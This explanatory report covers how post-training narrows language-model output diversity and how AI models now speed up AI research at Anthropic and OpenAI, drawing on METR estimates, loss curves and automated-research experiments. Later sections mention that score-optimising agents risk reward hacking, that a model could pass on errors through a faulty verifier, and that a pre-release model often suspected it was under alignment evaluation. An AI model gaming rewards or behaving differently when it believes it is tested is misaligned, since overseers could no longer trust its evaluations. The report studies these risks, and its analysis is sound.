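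The stage at which the damage occurs varies. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the share of questions to which a model gave essentially the same answer ten times. In a model descended from Mistral-7B, the share was zero before post-training, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. A model trained with another developer's recipe ended at 0.5%, while Qwen3-14B went from 1.0% as a base model to 28.5% as an assistant. The absolute figures depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. In the main test, one way of grouping answers gave 40% and another gave 79%.

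### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people won't recover much variety by using several models, because the models converge on similar answers. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations, 50 times each. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, though models from one company may share much of their training.

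The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities look high only because Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It was typically 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models' answers is compatible with quite different ideas.

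Part of the effect remains under the better comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The metaphors were also heavily concentrated, though not in two clusters. Among 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% used the weaver (some answers offered several metaphors), and many rarer images also appeared. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 90.2% used the river.

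Neither group knows how often people would choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers, the study shows that models are repetitive but not that they are more repetitive than people. It also doesn't establish that post-training causes the repetition, which Jiang and colleagues leave open.

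### Prose style

Human texts are easier to obtain for studies of style, since researchers can use writing that predates the wide use of language models. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared human and generated prose on grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models received 500 words of human text and wrote the next 500. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("smiling, she left") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Llama's base models were closer to the human text.

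*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama base model matched the range of human styles best. The old base model davinci-002 did well too, but its result is less clear evidence about post-training because the model also predates the use of text from earlier language models as training data.

The same tendencies appear when models edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked for minimal edits to essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while human revisers changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%. The models' edits made the essays more formal and less personal. Because the models were finished assistants, the experiment measures their effect on users, not how much post-training contributed to it.

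Models can have a distinctive style and still use a varied vocabulary and differ from one another. An earlier study described in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that human news texts had more varied grammar than generated ones but less varied vocabulary. Human writers also differed more from one another than from any of the models, as if each model wrote like an average person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models imitated review writers, and each kept a recognisable style of its own. Models can therefore be told apart by their prose even if they converge on the same ideas.

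### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training may narrow a model because of what raters like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better otherwise. They write the reward for an answer y as

true quality + α × log p(y)

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good answers, nothing else matters. If α is three times β, the power is 4, as in the earlier table on sharpening. There, the model's own confidence was the reward, whereas here the same pressure comes from people.

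The researchers looked for this taste in real ratings, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability, and α was clearly above zero with either of two base models. However, the more probable answer may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case the raters were rewarding quality.

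Preference models may add to the problem by ranking answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and a similar number for pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and preference models agreed less with the average rating on contested answers than overall. Agreement was also lower among answers of similar quality, though partly because correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores is narrower. If training treats an arbitrary preference between two good answers as a real difference, it will favour one over the other for no reason.

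### Ways to restore variety

Much of the lost variety is still recoverable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when a prompt called for an even spread over several options, even though they could describe the spread they were supposed to produce.

Verbalized sampling uses this. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke, and then picks from the list. The table shows the average semantic diversity of 30 samples per topic, on a scale from 0 to 100.

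| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, more than half of each gain came from asking for five answers, and the probabilities added four or five points. But for poems and stories, most of the increase that human judges noticed came with the probabilities. In one test, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

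*Verbalized Sampling* found that its method also made some predictions of behaviour more realistic. When models played people being asked to donate to charity, the amounts they gave came closer to those of the real participants, but their language remained more complex than the participants'.

Simpler prompt changes help less clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. A model then sorted the answers by idea. Among the answers it could sort, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. They didn't test whether the answers were good.

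A developer can also combine a base model with its post-trained version. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of Llama-3-8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. Ten answers from the base model contained about 8.1 distinct ones on average, compared with 2.6 for the post-trained model, but a preference model rated the base model's answers lower, at 1.28 against 7.62. Their method chooses between the two models for each word. One version uses the base model where that model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, since several continuations may be reasonable there, and uses the post-trained model for punctuation and words such as "and" and "if".

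Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% improvement in a combined measure of diversity and quality over the best alternative that needs no training. Their method resembles the hybrid that recovered most of the gain from RL by borrowing a few tokens. Using it requires running two models, and outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems because the companies don't release the base models.

Changing the training would spare users the effort. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data, train on many valid answers to one prompt, or reward novelty directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs. Depending on the model and the data, the outputs can be too uniform or too varied, and training on examples with the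 desired spread can correct either problem.

### What causes the losses

None of these studies varied the safety data alone, so they can't establish whether safety training makes models bland, as people often claim. Safety examples make up only a small part of the SFT data for Olmo 3's assistant, and variety fell in summaries, arithmetic and stories as well as in answers on contested values, so refusals probably don't explain most of the loss. Safety training could matter more for predicting human behaviour, since people sometimes lie, retaliate or say offensive things that developers train an assistant to avoid. To test this, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the safety examples and run both versions on Psych-201.

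Preference training is a better-supported cause, especially of the losses that Liu measured after DPO. A preference for approved behaviour would also fit the results on games. But human raters' preference for familiar text cannot directly explain DPO's effect on Olmo 3's assistant, because models produced or judged the preference pairs. It could explain the effect only if those models had learned the same preference from people.

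Imitation of model-written data is the best-supported explanation for the loss of variety, though the evidence comes from one family of models. The largest loss at any training stage came from imitating two teacher models, and using a wider range of sources partly reversed it. This resembles the loss of rare content when successive generations of models are trained on generated text, except that most of the loss happened in one step. The evidence still lacks a comparison between SFT on human answers and SFT on generated answers to the same prompts, with the same starting model and equal numbers of examples.

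Rewarding correct answers removes mistakes, which accounts for much of the lost variety in programming, but on GSM8K it also made the assistant's answers much more alike. A model that gives its own best answer inevitably predicts people less well on questions they usually get wrong. In principle, a model could learn to answer correctly when a user wants help and to predict the mistake when a researcher asks for it, but the models Shapira and colleagues tested did not do this from a prompt alone.

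## Records from laboratories whose models help build their successors

A model can also help improve later models without supplying any of their training data. At AI companies, models now write training code, find bugs in it, run experiments and propose methods, while people set the goals and choose what to keep. A round of this wider loop can take months and ends with a new model that may share no weights with the old one, whereas a round of self-training may consist of a few thousand answers and an update to the weights.

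Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes one case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

This wider loop becomes recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up development of the next. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point.

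### When progress speeds itself up

Help from AI doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because problems also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. Suppose each doubling of capability multiplies the speed of research by a, and makes the next doubling take b times as much work. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × b ÷ a

Progress accelerates only if each doubling speeds up research by a larger factor (a) than it increases the work needed for the next doubling (b). If the first doubling takes 12 months, a is 1.5 and b is 1.2, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If a is 1.2 and b is 1.5, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, even though AI makes research faster every time.

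The parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up also limit a, which is known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure counts only lines the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

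Neither figure measures the speed of research. The share would be 80% however much time the code saved, and the other 20% could include most of the difficult parts. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated what the rise might mean for researchers. If they spent half their time on code before AI, a standard economic model gives

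research output = √(code output × other output)

Eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. The true gain is smaller if AI uses more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa took 1.83 as a rough middle value, which reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4 times. Allowing also for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, research output rises to between 1.8 and 2.1 times its earlier level. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

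Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain in labour raises the pace of progress only 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5-fold. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's rate of progress.

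Staff estimates are another possible guide. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such estimates can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

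### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined the company using internal data on models, computing power and headcount, and interviews with about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the resulting estimates. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table compares the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

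| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

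METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a pace of 1.9 is an acceleration of 0.9, of which AI contributed about 0.7, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

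Laboratories buy computing power for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it for their experiments. By his calculation, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing power is counted separately. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra processors if AI hadn't given its researchers more ideas to test. But the answer matters for future progress, because a company can't add processors as quickly as it can copy software.

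The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI research assistants and may instead be a benefit from large-scale RL that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores show a similar change about a year later. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but METR credits AI with most of the acceleration that continues today.

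Outsiders can't check the reasons for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

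An earlier report shows how much such editing can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

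If the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Suppose capability growth comes half from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as in the square-root formula above, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates that four to nine times as much was needed at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times now, because new methods keep getting harder to find.

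Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure but is the same weak kind of evidence as the earlier surveys. Kwa's estimate of 2.5, based on code output from a few months earlier, is far lower. It leaves out help with tasks other than coding, and newer models may have widened the gap since. If these differences don't explain the gap, either one of the two calculations is badly off or AI accounts for less of the doubling than METR believes.

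### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average of −log(probability) for the actual next token, so lower is better. Binz and colleagues used the same measure for human responses. The models were tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase that they had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses are equivalent to giving every actual token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

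*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these data, fits two joined straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by less than 0.09 in four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Later models before 2026 therefore seem to have improved little on this measure. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its base training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. This explanation doesn't involve AI doing research, and gw treats it as the default, not as established fact. If it is right, the steep fall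 should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

The loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. It covers only base training, so it misses whatever RL adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, with much of the gain coming from RL. Conversely, the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports that capability indexes show no sharp break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which a test of next-token prediction cannot detect.

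Even if loss tracked capability perfectly, a drop in loss would not show whether people, AI or larger computers had caused it. The share of work that agents can finish alone is a more direct sign of AI's help. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

### Research with and without a score

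Controlled tests show more clearly which parts of research a model can do. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

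Agents have also run a whole research project. In April 2026, Anthropic gave them the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, shared findings with one another, and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

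In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

All three tests gave the agents a score to improve, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that raised it. This is much like a training loop with a reliable verifier, and it has the same risk of reward hacking if the score measures the wrong thing.

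Models do much worse when they have to judge research that nobody has scored. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on that many pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the result is only weak evidence that the best model can do the task. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

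Anthropic reports some progress on smaller judgements. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked models for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's step with the researcher's. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' steps better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but these results don't show that a model would steer a project better than the researcher.

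This difference could affect safety research more than capability research. Training speed and benchmark scores are easy to measure, while the value of a safety proposal often depends on how it would work on future models. If AI first speeds up research with measurable results, capability may advance faster than the understanding needed to control it. The August experiment shows that agents can help with safety too, once someone has found a way to measure progress on a problem.

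### Errors, review and tests

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. In the experiments on inherited traits, most traits faded when each round restarted from the original model. But a model that helps run the research can pass on errors in other ways, such as by writing a faulty verifier or reward. Every later model trained with that verifier or reward may learn the wrong behaviour, whatever weights it starts from.

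People may also have less time to catch such errors. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers have the same hours for eight times as much code, they can spend only an eighth as long on each line. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. It found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, but a reviewer from the same family of models may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Moser and colleagues also proved that no automatic gate can be guaranteed to accept every improvement and reject everything else.

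When a model recognises a test of its behaviour, good results are weaker evidence of what it would do with real control over its successor's training. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model would behave badly elsewhere.

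The main reply to these worries is that bottlenecks in research would leave people time to respond. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and some experiments take weeks however fast the researchers are. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour raises the pace only about 3.5 times if computing power stays the same. Poor judgement could also waste much of the extra work, as the results on TASTE suggest.

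Anthropic thinks progress could stall but considers this unlikely. It argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models already do this well, it says, and people could keep setting the direction while AI did the rest. Computing power is also growing, and Kwa estimates the rate at about threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that would raise the pace about 1.6 times a year without any gain in labour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore cannot see the evidence for the conclusion that matters most to this argument.

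METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. It adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Limits on speed and on access

Pachocki wants laboratories to use measurements such as loss to pace themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures and published his company's loss curve in reply, but he notes that loss does not account for RL. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on loss would encourage companies to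 get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5, its general-use model, will help develop frontier models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that this concentrates power. Limits on customers don't slow the self-improvement loop inside the company that sets them. METR's estimate strengthens Howard's objection, because if AI help can nearly double a laboratory's pace, a company that uses this help while restricting it for others may pull further ahead of them and of the outside researchers who could check its work. Unrestricted access would spread that advantage more widely, but it would also let less careful developers speed up.
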